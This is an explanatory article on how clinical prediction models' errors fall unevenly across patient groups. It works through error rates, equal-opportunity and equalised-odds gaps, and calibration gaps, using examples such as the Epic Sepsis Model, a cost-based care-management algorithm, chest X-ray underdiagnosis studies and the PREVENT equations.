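# Subgroup error disparity in clinical prediction models: error-distribution indices, equal-opportunity gaps and calibration gaps

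## What does it mean for a clinical model's errors to fall unevenly on patients?

Subgroup error disparity is a difference between groups of patients in how often, or in what way, a clinical prediction model is wrong. A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has or will have a given health outcome, such as a heart attack in someone with chest pain or readmission within a month of leaving hospital. Doctors and health systems use these estimates to decide whom to test, whom to treat and whom to admit to programmes with limited places. A subgroup is a set of patients who share a characteristic such as sex, race, age band or insurance type.

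When a clinical model misses a case, a sick patient may go untreated, while a false alarm can send a well patient for needless tests or drugs. Two groups can therefore have the same number of errors but be harmed very differently. The equal-opportunity gap compares the share of sick patients the model identifies in each group. A calibration gap concerns how well predicted risks match actual outcomes. The Error Distribution Disparity Index (EDDI), introduced in 2024, starts from each group's share of wrong predictions. These measures can disagree, as the example of one hospital model shows.

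### From the record to the alert

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Many US hospitals screen for it with the Epic Sepsis Model, part of Epic Systems' electronic record software. Epic counted 731 hospitals using the second version in August 2025, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested that version on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals in the late summer and autumn of 2024. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of the stays, or 3.3%.

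Every 15 minutes, the model uses data from the patient's record, such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and medications, to produce a score from 0 to 100. The hospital picks a decision threshold, the score at or above which the software alerts a clinician. Tuttle and colleagues used 25, which Epic recommended for a first evaluation. The right value varies between health systems. Wong and colleagues examined four, each with a locally tuned copy of the model, and the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37. In the Boston study, the model ran without alerting clinicians, so it did not affect anyone's treatment.

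Because a single stay produces many scores, Tuttle and colleagues used one to classify each patient. For patients who developed sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the whole stay. They counted a patient as flagged if that score reached 25.

### Counting the mistakes

The model either flags a patient or does not, and the patient either has the outcome or does not, so each patient falls into one of four cells. Here are 100 invented patients.

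| | Has the outcome | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 (true positives) | 9 (false positives) | 15 |
| Not flagged | 4 (false negatives) | 81 (true negatives) | 85 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The basic rates differ in which patients they divide by.

| Rate | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of the group that has the outcome | 10/100 = 10% |
| True positive rate (TPR), or sensitivity | Share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags | 6/10 = 60% |
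| False negative rate (FNR) | Share of patients with the outcome whom the model misses; 1 − TPR | 4/10 = 40% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags; 1 − specificity | 9/90 = 10% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged patients who have the outcome | 6/15 = 40% |
| Error rate | Share of all patients whose predicted class is wrong | (4 + 9)/100 = 13% |

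The error rate follows from three of the others. The number of missed cases is the FNR times the number of patients with the outcome, and the number of false alarms is the FPR times the number without it. Adding the two and dividing by the size of the group gives

error rate = prevalence × FNR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR.

The overall error rate in the example is 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.13. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* (Grunau and Linn, 2018) gives the equivalent identity for accuracy, which is one minus the error rate.

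A model's error rate is a weighted average of its miss rate among patients with the disease and its false-alarm rate among those without it, and the weights are the proportions of patients with and without the disease. Grunau and Linn give the example of an exercise test for coronary disease that catches about 60% of people with the disease and correctly clears about 91% of those without it. The test is wrong for 10.6% of patients when 5% of them have the disease, 24.5% when half do, and 36.9% when 90% do. Two groups can therefore have different error rates even when the model has the same miss rate and false-alarm rate in both.

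The reverse also happens, as in the sepsis model. The first five columns of figures below come from Tuttle and colleagues' published results by age, with specificity converted to FPR. The last column is calculated from them using the identity.

| Age | Stays | Sepsis cases | Prevalence | TPR | FPR | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 7,647 | 54 | 0.7% | 35.2% | 0.8% | about 1.3% |
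| 34 to 69 | 16,485 | 445 | 2.7% | 58.9% | 8.9% | about 9.8% |
| Over 69 | 7,808 | 550 | 7.0% | 67.1% | 32.2% | about 32% |

The model's error rate is about 25 times lower for the youngest patients than for the oldest. Yet it missed 35 of the 54 young patients who developed sepsis, close to two in three, compared with one in three among the over-69s. The young have a low error rate because very few of them have sepsis and the model rarely flags them. A model that never flagged anyone under 34 would have an even lower error rate for this group, 0.7%, while missing all 54 cases. With only 54 cases, the true TPR for this group could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 49%, but even 49% is well below the figure for the oldest patients.

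Older patients get most of the false alarms, while younger patients with sepsis are more likely to be missed. No single error rate shows which group is worse off, because that depends on a judgment about how much harm each kind of error does.

### How a good overall score hides a small group

The rates above all depend on a threshold. Two other properties describe the scores themselves.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients with the outcome above those without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*). Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

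Calibration is the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have the outcome. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a sepsis score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

In the Boston data the AUROC was 0.86 overall and 0.87 for patients under 34. The model ranked younger patients about as well as patients overall, but a threshold of 25 was too high to catch most of their sepsis. The 0.86 also overstates the model's performance, because patients without sepsis usually had shorter stays and so less time to set off a false alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked each stay hour by hour for whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a score, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV fell from 14.5%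 to about 4%.

Overall results can also hide a model's errors in a group because the group is small. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 patients, 950 in group A and 50 in group B, and a fifth of each group has the outcome. In group A, the model flags 171 of the 190 patients with the outcome and wrongly flags 38 of the 760 without it. In group B, it flags 4 of the 10 with the outcome and wrongly flags 2 of the other 40. Overall, the model is right about 935 patients and catches 87.5% of the cases, which most people would call good, but its TPR is 90% in group A and 40% in group B. If it had caught 9 of the 10 cases in group B, overall accuracy would have risen only from 93.5% to 94%, a difference few people choosing between models would notice.

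*Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies that set out to detect or reduce bias in models built on electronic health records. Eight of the 20 still used only general performance measures, such as accuracy, sensitivity and AUROC, which can hide differences between groups.

### When the recorded outcome is not the truth

Every measure of subgroup error, from the plain error rate to EDDI, treats the outcome labels as correct, even though someone had to decide which patients had the outcome.

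Whether a patient is counted as having sepsis depends partly on what doctors did. The definition that Tuttle and colleagues used requires an order for a body fluid culture, an order for antibiotics and a worsening score for organ dysfunction. A patient whose infection no doctor suspected is therefore recorded as free of sepsis, and a low score for that patient counts as a correct prediction. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the model's TPR for that group can look better than it is.

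The choice of definition matters even when records are careful. Dutta and colleagues ran the sepsis model on 198,494 hospital encounters in another Massachusetts health system and checked the same scores against three standard definitions of sepsis, one common in research, one used for hospital quality reporting and one used for public health surveillance. The definitions identified 5,832, 2,366 and 3,881 cases respectively, and the model's AUROCs were 0.89, 0.94 and 0.85. Among the 135,163 visits in which the emergency department sent the patient home, the definitions identified 374, 44 and 6 cases. An estimate of the model's performance for these patients could therefore rest on hundreds of cases or only six, depending on the definition.

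Clinical data often don't record the outcome that developers want to predict, so they use a proxy outcome, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. This causes problems when the proxy fits some patients worse than others. Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025), in *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, describe a model that warns of circulatory failure in intensive care. Their data had no direct record of circulatory failure, so they used high blood lactate and low arterial pressure as a proxy. Neurological patients often receive drugs that keep their blood pressure up, so the proxy may be wrong for them.

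*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the best-known example, a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes offer extra nursing support and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. The algorithm uses a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical spending in the next. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically for the programme, and the hospital asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

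Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They tested a form of calibration that requires the average of an outcome Y at any given score R to be the same in both groups, or E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]. They ran the test twice, with a different outcome for Y each time.

The algorithm was calibrated across race for cost but not for health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and costs were similar across the rest of the range. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes control, kidney function and anaemia at the same score. These measurements are important because a count of diagnosed conditions depends on how often people see a doctor,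 and may well understate illness in a group with poorer access to care.

Access to care also links the two results. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients, so an accurate prediction of their spending underestimated their need. A two-by-two table with "high cost" as its outcome would also have hidden this underestimate, because a sick patient with low spending would have counted as a correct negative.

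To see how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The exact figure depends on measuring need by a count of health conditions, so it is better read as a rough indication of scale than as a target.

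They then trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, again without race, and changed only the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The top 3% under the chronic-conditions model accounted for a smaller share of all spending than the top 3% under the total-cost model (12.1% versus 16.5%), but a larger share of active chronic conditions (14.8% versus 10.5%).

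The manufacturer repeated this single-hospital analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide and found the same disparity. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Later work on the same case suggests that the problem is hard to see from performance figures alone. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, use the term "performance-invariant bias" for a model that is equally accurate for two groups because the label is skewed. They estimated how hard each group's data were for a model to learn. Among high-risk patients, this difficulty differed clearly between Black and White patients when the label was cost, and the difference disappeared when the label was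 chronic conditions.

Adding data does not necessarily help either. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, using the synthetic version of the records that Obermeyer's team had released. One model used everything available, including past spending and demographics, and the other used only current health. The extra information would have improved the prediction of cost, but the researchers judged both models on finding patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every programme size they tried, the model that used only current health found more of those patients and enrolled more Black patients.

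## What do equal-opportunity and equalised-odds gaps measure?

The Boston sepsis model detected 35% of the sepsis cases in patients under 34 and 67% of those in patients over 69. That 32-percentage-point difference in true positive rate is an equal-opportunity gap. An equalised-odds gap also includes the difference in false positive rate, here between 0.8% for the youngest patients and 32.2% for the oldest.

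### The two definitions

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed both criteria as tests for discrimination in decisions such as lending. Let Y be the true outcome (1 if the patient has the disease), Ŷ the model's decision (1 if it flags the patient) and A the patient's group. A model satisfies equalised odds if Ŷ and A are independent given Y. For two groups, labelled 0 and 1, this means

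A binary classifier satisfies equalised odds when Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for both y = 1 and y = 0, meaning that its true-positive rate and false-positive rate are the same in groups A = 0 and A = 1.

The equation holds for patients with the disease (y = 1) when the two groups have the same TPR, and for patients without it (y = 0) when the groups have the same FPR. Equal opportunity is weaker because it requires only the y = 1 condition, so a sick patient's chance of being flagged should not depend on the patient's group. Equalised odds also requires this for well patients.

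Equal opportunity and equalised odds condition on the true outcome, whereas a simpler rule, demographic parity, requires only that the model flag the same share of every group. Hardt and colleagues rejected demographic parity because a model can satisfy it by flagging patients accurately in one group and at random in another, and because it rules out a perfect model whenever the outcome is more common in some groups than in others. In the Boston data sepsis was ten times as common among the oldest patients as among the youngest, so a model that flagged exactly the patients with sepsis would violate demographic parity by flagging the oldest at ten times the rate of the youngest. It would satisfy equalised odds, as any perfect model does. A model that flagged nobody would also satisfy equalised odds, because its TPR and FPR would be zero in every group, so a gap of zero does not mean that a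 model is accurate.

In the lending example, Y = 1 meant repaying the loan, and equal opportunity meant that people who would repay had the same chance of getting one. In medicine, Y = 1 is usually an illness, and the opportunity is a test, a treatment or further review. Equal opportunity therefore suits decisions in which missed cases cause most of the harm. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) makes this argument for models that predict hospital readmission. A high-risk patient whom the model misses goes home without nursing visits or help with medicines, while a false alarm takes up a coordinator's time.

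### One gap, several numbers

An equalised-odds gap has two parts, and there is no standard way to combine them into the single figure that people usually want when comparing models. The following example uses an invented model tested on three groups.

| Group | Flagged, of those with the outcome | TPR | Flagged, of those without it | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 100 | 80% | 40 of 400 | 10% |
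| B | 42 of 60 | 70% | 50 of 200 | 25% |
| C | 10 of 20 | 50% | 10 of 100 | 10% |

The differences between pairs of groups, in percentage points, are:

| Pair | TPR difference | FPR difference |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 15 |
| A and C | 30 | 0 |
| B and C | 20 | 15 |
| Largest | 30 | 15 |
| Average | 20 | 10 |

- **Larger of the two differences.** Roy and colleagues define the gap between groups a and b as max(|TPRₐ − TPR_b|, |FPRₐ − FPR_b|). For the worst pair this gives 30 points.
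- **Average of the two differences.** Averaging the largest TPR difference and the largest FPR difference gives (30 + 15)/2 = 22.5 points.
- **Average over all pairs.** Wang, Pillai and colleagues (2024), in *FairEHR-CLP*, average each rate's differences over every pair of groups and then average the two results, which gives (20 + 10)/2 = 15 points.

The three methods thus give gaps of 30, 22.5 and 15 for the same predictions. The last, the average over pairs, matters here because Wang and colleagues reported it alongside EDDI in the paper that introduced EDDI. As the number of groups grows, this average shrinks the effect of a single badly served group. If one group's TPR is 30 points below an equal TPR in all the others, the average is 12 points with five groups and 6 with ten. Wang and colleagues also averaged over five attributes (gender, race, ethnicity, age and insurance), so a single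 badly served group could move their final figure only slightly.

Taking the larger difference avoids the dilution, but a gap of 30 points could then be a difference in missed disease or in false alarms. The reader also can't tell from an absolute difference which group had the higher error rate.

Some researchers use a ratio instead, where 1 means equal rates and lower values mean larger gaps. Carbunaru, Neshatvar and colleagues (2024) used one in *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer* for a model that predicts death within five years of bladder removal. Setting a separate threshold for each group raised the ratio from 0.619 to 0.750, but it also raised the FPR, the share of survivors wrongly predicted to die, from 83.0% to 88.9%. The groups' rates became more alike partly because the model did worse for survivors overall.

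The abbreviation EOD is also ambiguous. Roy and colleagues use it for the equalised-odds difference. In *EQPO*, a method for training medical image-and-text models to perform more evenly, Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025) report an EOD alongside a separate FPR difference, which suggests that they mean the equal-opportunity difference. For groups A and B above, EOD would be 15 points under the first definition and 10 under the second.

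### Missed disease on chest X-rays

The best-known clinical use of these measures is *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained one type of neural network on each of three public US collections of chest X-rays, and on all three combined. The collections held 371,858 images from a Boston hospital, 223,648 from Stanford and 112,120 from the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The networks were given only the images, not the patients' sex, age, race or insurance. For each dataset, the researchers trained five copies from different random starting points and averaged the results. Discrimination was good, with an average AUROC across the diagnostic labels of between 0.81 and 0.86.

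One of the labels was "no finding", meaning that the X-ray showed no disease. The researchers defined the underdiagnosis rate as the proportion of patients with a disease to whom the model gave this label. This is the FPR for "no finding". If disease is the outcome, it is the FNR, so a difference in underdiagnosis between groups is an equal-opportunity gap. The researchers used the same threshold for all patients, choosing the one with the highest F1 score (the harmonic mean of PPV and TPR).

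In the Boston data, the only collection in the study with race and insurance records, underdiagnosis was more common in women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Underdiagnosis tended to be more common still in patients who belonged to more than one of these groups. For example, the model missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in White women. Women and younger patients also had the highest underdiagnosis rates in the Stanford and combined data. In the NIH data, the rates were highest in men and patients over 80, though the NIH test set had only 37 "no finding" images for that age group.

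The groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was biased towards labelling these patients healthy, since a model that was only noisier for them would have made more errors of both kinds.

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) gave another possible explanation for this pattern, which is that a single threshold will produce unequal error rates when groups differ in how much disease they have. In the Stanford data, "no finding" applied to 7% to 9% of women over 40, depending on race, and to 14% to 21% of women under 40. They also questioned the labels, because if doctors had underdiagnosed a group, the test data would contain the same mistakes as the training data. A biased model would then agree with the faulty labels and show no gap,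 while a fair model would detect the missed disease and appear to make errors.

The criteria proposed by Hardt and colleagues use only the outcome, the prediction and the group. They proved that no test restricted to these three can always distinguish situations that people would judge differently. An equal-opportunity gap shows that a model misses a larger share of the sick people in one group, but not why.

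The threshold explanation has since gained a good deal of support. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, built 117 chest X-ray models from nine publicly available image-analysis networks and tested them separately in Boston and at Stanford. No model showed a statistically significant race difference in AUROC at either hospital. These models predicted diseases, so a false positive is a false alarm. At a shared threshold, the race groups differed significantly in FPR in 107 of the models at one hospital and 54 at the other, with median differences of 12 and 6 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed cases. This pattern occurs when a model ranks patients equally well in two groups but gives one group higher scores throughout, because a shared threshold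 then produces more false alarms in that group and more missed cases in the other.

A further 299 models gave the same result, including some trained on images balanced by race. Finding no significant differences in AUROC doesn't prove there are none, but a pattern this consistent makes the shared threshold the likelier source of most of the race gap within a hospital.

When an error gap comes from the choice of threshold, the patients whom the model misses are no better off, but the remedy differs because a hospital can move a threshold without retraining the model. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warned against separate thresholds for each group, partly because thresholds set on small groups are unreliable and partly because the software would need to know each patient's group.

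Newer kinds of model still have large gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a model trained on X-rays and their written reports, without disease labels. On 666 Stanford X-rays it matched or beat radiologists at detecting three conditions, but its gaps in missed cases between groups were larger than theirs. On a Spanish collection, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45 of the 48 findings tested. Age was also the largest source of disparity in *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities* (2026), which compared three models on chest CT scans. As with sepsis in Boston, the models missed more cases in younger patients: 63% to 80% in those aged 18 to 40, compared with 31% to 41% in those aged 75 to 90.

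### What the gaps leave out

Groups can have different positive predictive values (PPVs) even when both gaps are zero. The 100 invented patients in the previous section had a TPR of 60%, an FPR of 10% and a prevalence of 10%, which gave a PPV of 40%. In a second group with the same TPR and FPR but a prevalence of 2%, the PPV is (0.02 × 0.60)/(0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.10), or about 11%. Almost nine in ten alerts in the second group are therefore false, and clinicians may well learn to ignore them.

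In the chest X-ray study, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also measured the share of patients cleared by the model who were in fact ill. This share tended to be lower for women than for men and for younger than for older patients. Although the model was more likely to miss disease in young patients who had it, the young patients it cleared were more likely to be healthy, because a smaller share of young patients were ill to begin with.

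Equal-opportunity and equalised-odds gaps depend on whether each predicted risk is above the threshold, not on its size. With a threshold of 20%, a missed patient with a predicted risk of 19% counts the same as one with a predicted risk of 1%, though a doctor who sees the number might look again at the first patient and would probably send the second home. Two groups can have the same TPR even if the model badly understates risk in only one of them, which a calibration gap would show. A model generally can't have both equal error rates and good calibration in every group, for reasons given later.

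Hardt and colleagues also defined equalised odds for a whole score. If the score is independent of group given the true outcome, the criterion holds at any threshold. Most published gaps are measured at a single threshold, so they don't show the disparity at other thresholds. Both gaps are zero if the threshold is so low that the model flags everyone or so high that it flags no one, and they can take almost any value in between.

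Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, measured how much the choice of threshold matters for rare findings on chest X-rays. They kept a model's scores fixed, so its AUROC would not change, and switched from the thresholds with the best F1 score to those that caught the most cases in the worst-served group, provided at least 5% of the flags were correct. On 78,946 Boston images, the share of rare findings missed fell from 86.6% to 74.1%, and in the worst-served racial group from 94.5% to 88.0%. Flags for rare findings roughly tripled, from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 X-rays. On a Vietnamese test set, the share missed fell further, from 47.1% to 26.9%, but that result rests on 56 cases and took eight times as many flags.

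### Why people use them anyway

The main argument for these gaps is that each rate counts a mistake that happens to a patient. Roy and colleagues illustrate this for sepsis with an estimate that, in septic shock, each hour's delay in effective antibiotics is associated with a fall in survival of about 7.6%. The 32-point gap in Boston means that, for every 100 young and 100 old patients with sepsis, the model would have failed to raise an alert for 32 more of the young ones. A doctor can weigh that difference, whereas a difference in overall error rate, or an equalised-odds gap that blends two rates, does not directly show how many more patients in one group the model would miss.

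In other settings, false alarms can be the more serious error. Doctors use predictions of death in intensive care partly to decide when to talk to families about the goals of treatment. If the model wrongly predicts death more often in one group, some of those families may have that conversation too early. Roy and colleagues note that the intensity of treatment at the end of life already differs by race. The FPR gap would show this disparity in false alarms, but the equal-opportunity gap would not, because it is calculated only from patients who died.

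The argument depends on the recorded outcome being the right one. Carbunaru and colleagues advise against comparing error rates when that outcome may be biased, as spending was in the care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined.

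## What does a calibration gap between patient groups measure?

A calibration gap is a difference between groups in how well a model's predicted risks match what happens to the patients. Suppose a model gives 100 men and 100 women a 10% risk of a heart attack, and 10 of the men and 20 of the women go on to have one. The predicted risk matches the observed rate for the men but is half the observed rate for the women. With a decision threshold of 20%, the equal-opportunity gap would be zero, because the model would flag none of the 200 patients.

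Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, define the calibration curve as c(s) = P(Y = 1 | S = s), the share of patients with predicted risk s who have the outcome. A model is calibrated if c(s) = s at every s, and it underestimates risk wherever c(s) is higher than s. Group calibration requires the same within each group A:

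E[Y | S = s, A] = s.

A weaker criterion, called sufficiency, requires only that every group have the same calibration curve, even if the predictions are miscalibrated. A model that predicts twice everyone's true risk can meet it. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the care-management algorithm against this weaker criterion.

### From a single ratio to a whole curve

The coarsest check, calibration-in-the-large, compares the number of patients who had the outcome with the number the model predicted, which is the sum of all patients' predicted risks. The observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio is 1 if the two match and above 1 if the model underestimates risk. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women,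 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, the ratio was 1.23, so there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted.

An O:E ratio of 1 for all patients together can result from errors in opposite directions in different groups. In *Same Hospital, Different Outcome*, researchers in northern Israel fitted one model of death in hospital to 487 stroke patients. The model predicted 41 deaths, and 41 occurred. But it predicted 25.4 deaths among Jewish patients, of whom 31 died, and 15.6 among Arab patients, of whom 10 died. The O:E ratios were 1.22 and 0.64. With so few deaths, both confidence intervals include 1, so chance could explain either ratio taken alone.

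The calibration intercept and slope come from a logistic regression of the outcome on the model's own predictions. Writing logit(s) for ln(s/(1 − s)), the intercept is α in

logit P(Y = 1) = α + logit(s),

and the slope is β in

logit P(Y = 1) = a + β logit(s).

An intercept above 0 means that the model underestimates risk on average. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81, so the true odds were about 2.25 times the predicted odds, and a predicted risk of 10% corresponded to a true risk of roughly 20%. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, too high for the patients at highest risk and too low for those at lowest risk, while a slope above 1 means that they are too close together. ADNEX's slope was 0.93, so its predictions had about the right spread.

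Researchers who test heart-risk equations often use "calibration slope" differently, reading a slope above 1 as underestimation and a slope below 1 as overestimation, as in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*. Readers need to check which meaning applies before comparing groups.

The calibration curve itself shows the most detail of these checks. Analysts either sort patients into bins by predicted risk and plot the observed share in each bin, or fit a smooth line through the individual outcomes. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the binned version into one number. For a group of n patients,

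ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |o_b − p_b|,

where n_b is the number of patients in bin b, o_b is the share of them who had the outcome and p_b is their average predicted risk. The integrated calibration index does the same for a smooth curve, averaging the absolute distance between prediction and curve over all patients.

Here is the calculation for an invented model of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on 1,000 patients in each of two groups.

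| Predicted risk | Patients in each group | Average prediction | Observed, group A | Observed, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7.5% | 500 | 5% | 2% (10 events) | 8% (40 events) |
| 7.5% to 20% | 300 | 12% | 10% (30 events) | 14% (42 events) |
| Above 20% | 200 | 25% | 22% (44 events) | 28% (56 events) |

In group A, the differences are 3, 2 and 3 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.7 points. Group B has differences of the same size and therefore the same ECE. If the calibration gap is the difference between the two ECEs, it is zero.

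Yet the model overestimates risk throughout group A and underestimates it throughout group B. It predicted 111 events in each group, but 84 occurred in A and 138 in B, giving O:E ratios of 0.76 and 1.24. When the groups are pooled, the observed shares exactly match the predicted 5%, 12% and 25%, so the ECE for all 2,000 patients is zero and the model appears perfectly calibrated.

### Why calibration matters at a fixed treatment threshold

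Calibration matters most when a guideline tells doctors to act at a particular risk. A threshold implies a judgment about how many needless treatments are worth accepting for each useful one. According to Van Calster and colleagues, a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine false positives for each true positive. By the same arithmetic, 7.5% means accepting about 12. Pfohl and colleagues show that a single threshold is best for everyone if the model is calibrated in every group and the benefits and harms of treatment are the same across groups.

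If a model is miscalibrated in one group, the same score cut-off corresponds to a different true risk in that group. In the example above, the 500 patients in group B with the lowest scores had an average predicted risk of 5% but a true average of 8%. A doctor who started treatment at 7.5% would not treat them, although their average risk is high enough. To treat group B at a true risk of 7.5%, the doctor would need a score cut-off somewhat below 5%. An error of the same size doesn't change treatment for group A's lowest-scoring patients, because their predicted and true average risks are both below the threshold.

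*A fibrosis-informed refinement of the intermediate-risk stratum for statin allocation* describes the threshold in the 2018 US cholesterol guideline. The "intermediate" band, in which doctors and patients would discuss a statin, began at a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 7.5% on the Pooled Cohort Equations. The 2026 guideline replaced those equations with a newer set, PREVENT, and recommends cholesterol-lowering drugs from a risk of 5%, according to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*.

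The 7.5% threshold still applies to blood pressure. The American Heart Association's *Use of Risk Assessment to Guide Decision Making for Blood Pressure Management* recommends drug treatment for adults with stage 1 hypertension (130–139/80–89 mm Hg) whose PREVENT risk is at least 7.5%. Patients below 7.5% first try three to six months of lifestyle changes, according to the American College of Cardiology's *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* (2025). For these patients, an underestimated risk therefore delays drug treatment but does not necessarily prevent it.

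PREVENT does not use race as an input, and it underestimates risk in some groups and overestimates it in others. Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups*, tested it on 542,848 members of a Californian health system. The ratio of predicted to observed risk was 0.84 in White adults, 1.18 in Asian adults and 1.39 in Korean adults. If these ratios hold near the threshold, a predicted risk of 7.5% corresponds to a true risk of about 8.9% for a White patient and 5.4% for a Korean patient. Analyzing Asian adults as a single group would have missed much of the overestimate for Korean adults.

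Some of the underestimation of White patients' risk may come from the researchers' use of the Kaplan–Meier method to measure observed risk. This method inflates event rates when many people die of other causes first, as Harris, Bilker and Hennessy (2026) note in *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations*. They also describe a study of 2.5 million US veterans that avoided this problem. Overall calibration was good, with a slope of 1.09, but the slope for Black veterans was 1.29, meaning that PREVENT underestimated their risk. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* reports slopes close to 1 for community patients in all the racial and ethnic groups tested, so the size of the gap seems to depend on the population.

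### Faults of the summary numbers

ECE takes absolute differences, so it ignores the direction of errors and gave groups A and B the same score. It also weights bins by their number of patients, not by their importance for treatment. A large error at a predicted risk of 40% counts in full even if every doctor would treat at that risk, while a small error near the treatment threshold can change whether many patients are treated.

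The expected calibration error (ECE) also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 5% for 100 patients and 15% for another 100, and 10 patients in each set have the outcome. With one bin for each set, the predictions are off by 5 percentage points in both bins, so the ECE is 5 points. With a single bin, the average prediction and the observed rate are both 10%, so the ECE is zero. Two hospitals that use different bins can report different values for the same predictions. For the same reason, a comparison between patient groups is hard to interpret if each group's bin edges come from its own percentiles.

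Chance alone also raises ECE, especially in small groups. Even if every prediction is correct, the observed share in a bin will differ slightly from the true risk, and a chance excess in one bin can't cancel a chance shortfall in another. For a perfectly calibrated model and a true risk of 10%, the average difference is about 0.8 percentage points in a bin of 1,000 patients and 3.3 in a bin of 50, so the model would appear four times worse calibrated for the smaller group. In tests of calibration across many subpopulations, *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) reports that metrics are "mostly noise" unless analysts scale each group's error by the noise expected in it.

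A debiased estimator subtracts the part of the error that chance would produce. The simplest one works on squared differences, and for each bin it calculates

(o_b − p_b)² − o_b(1 − o_b)/(n_b − 1).

The second term estimates the variance of the observed share. If the model predicts 10% for 50 patients and 7 of them (14%) have the outcome, the squared difference is 0.0016 and the correction is 0.0025. The result is below zero, so there is no evidence of miscalibration. If the model predicts 10% for 1,000 patients and 140 have the outcome, the correction is only 0.0001 and the estimated error is about 3.8 percentage points. The correction removes the bias, but an estimate from 50 patients is still unreliable.

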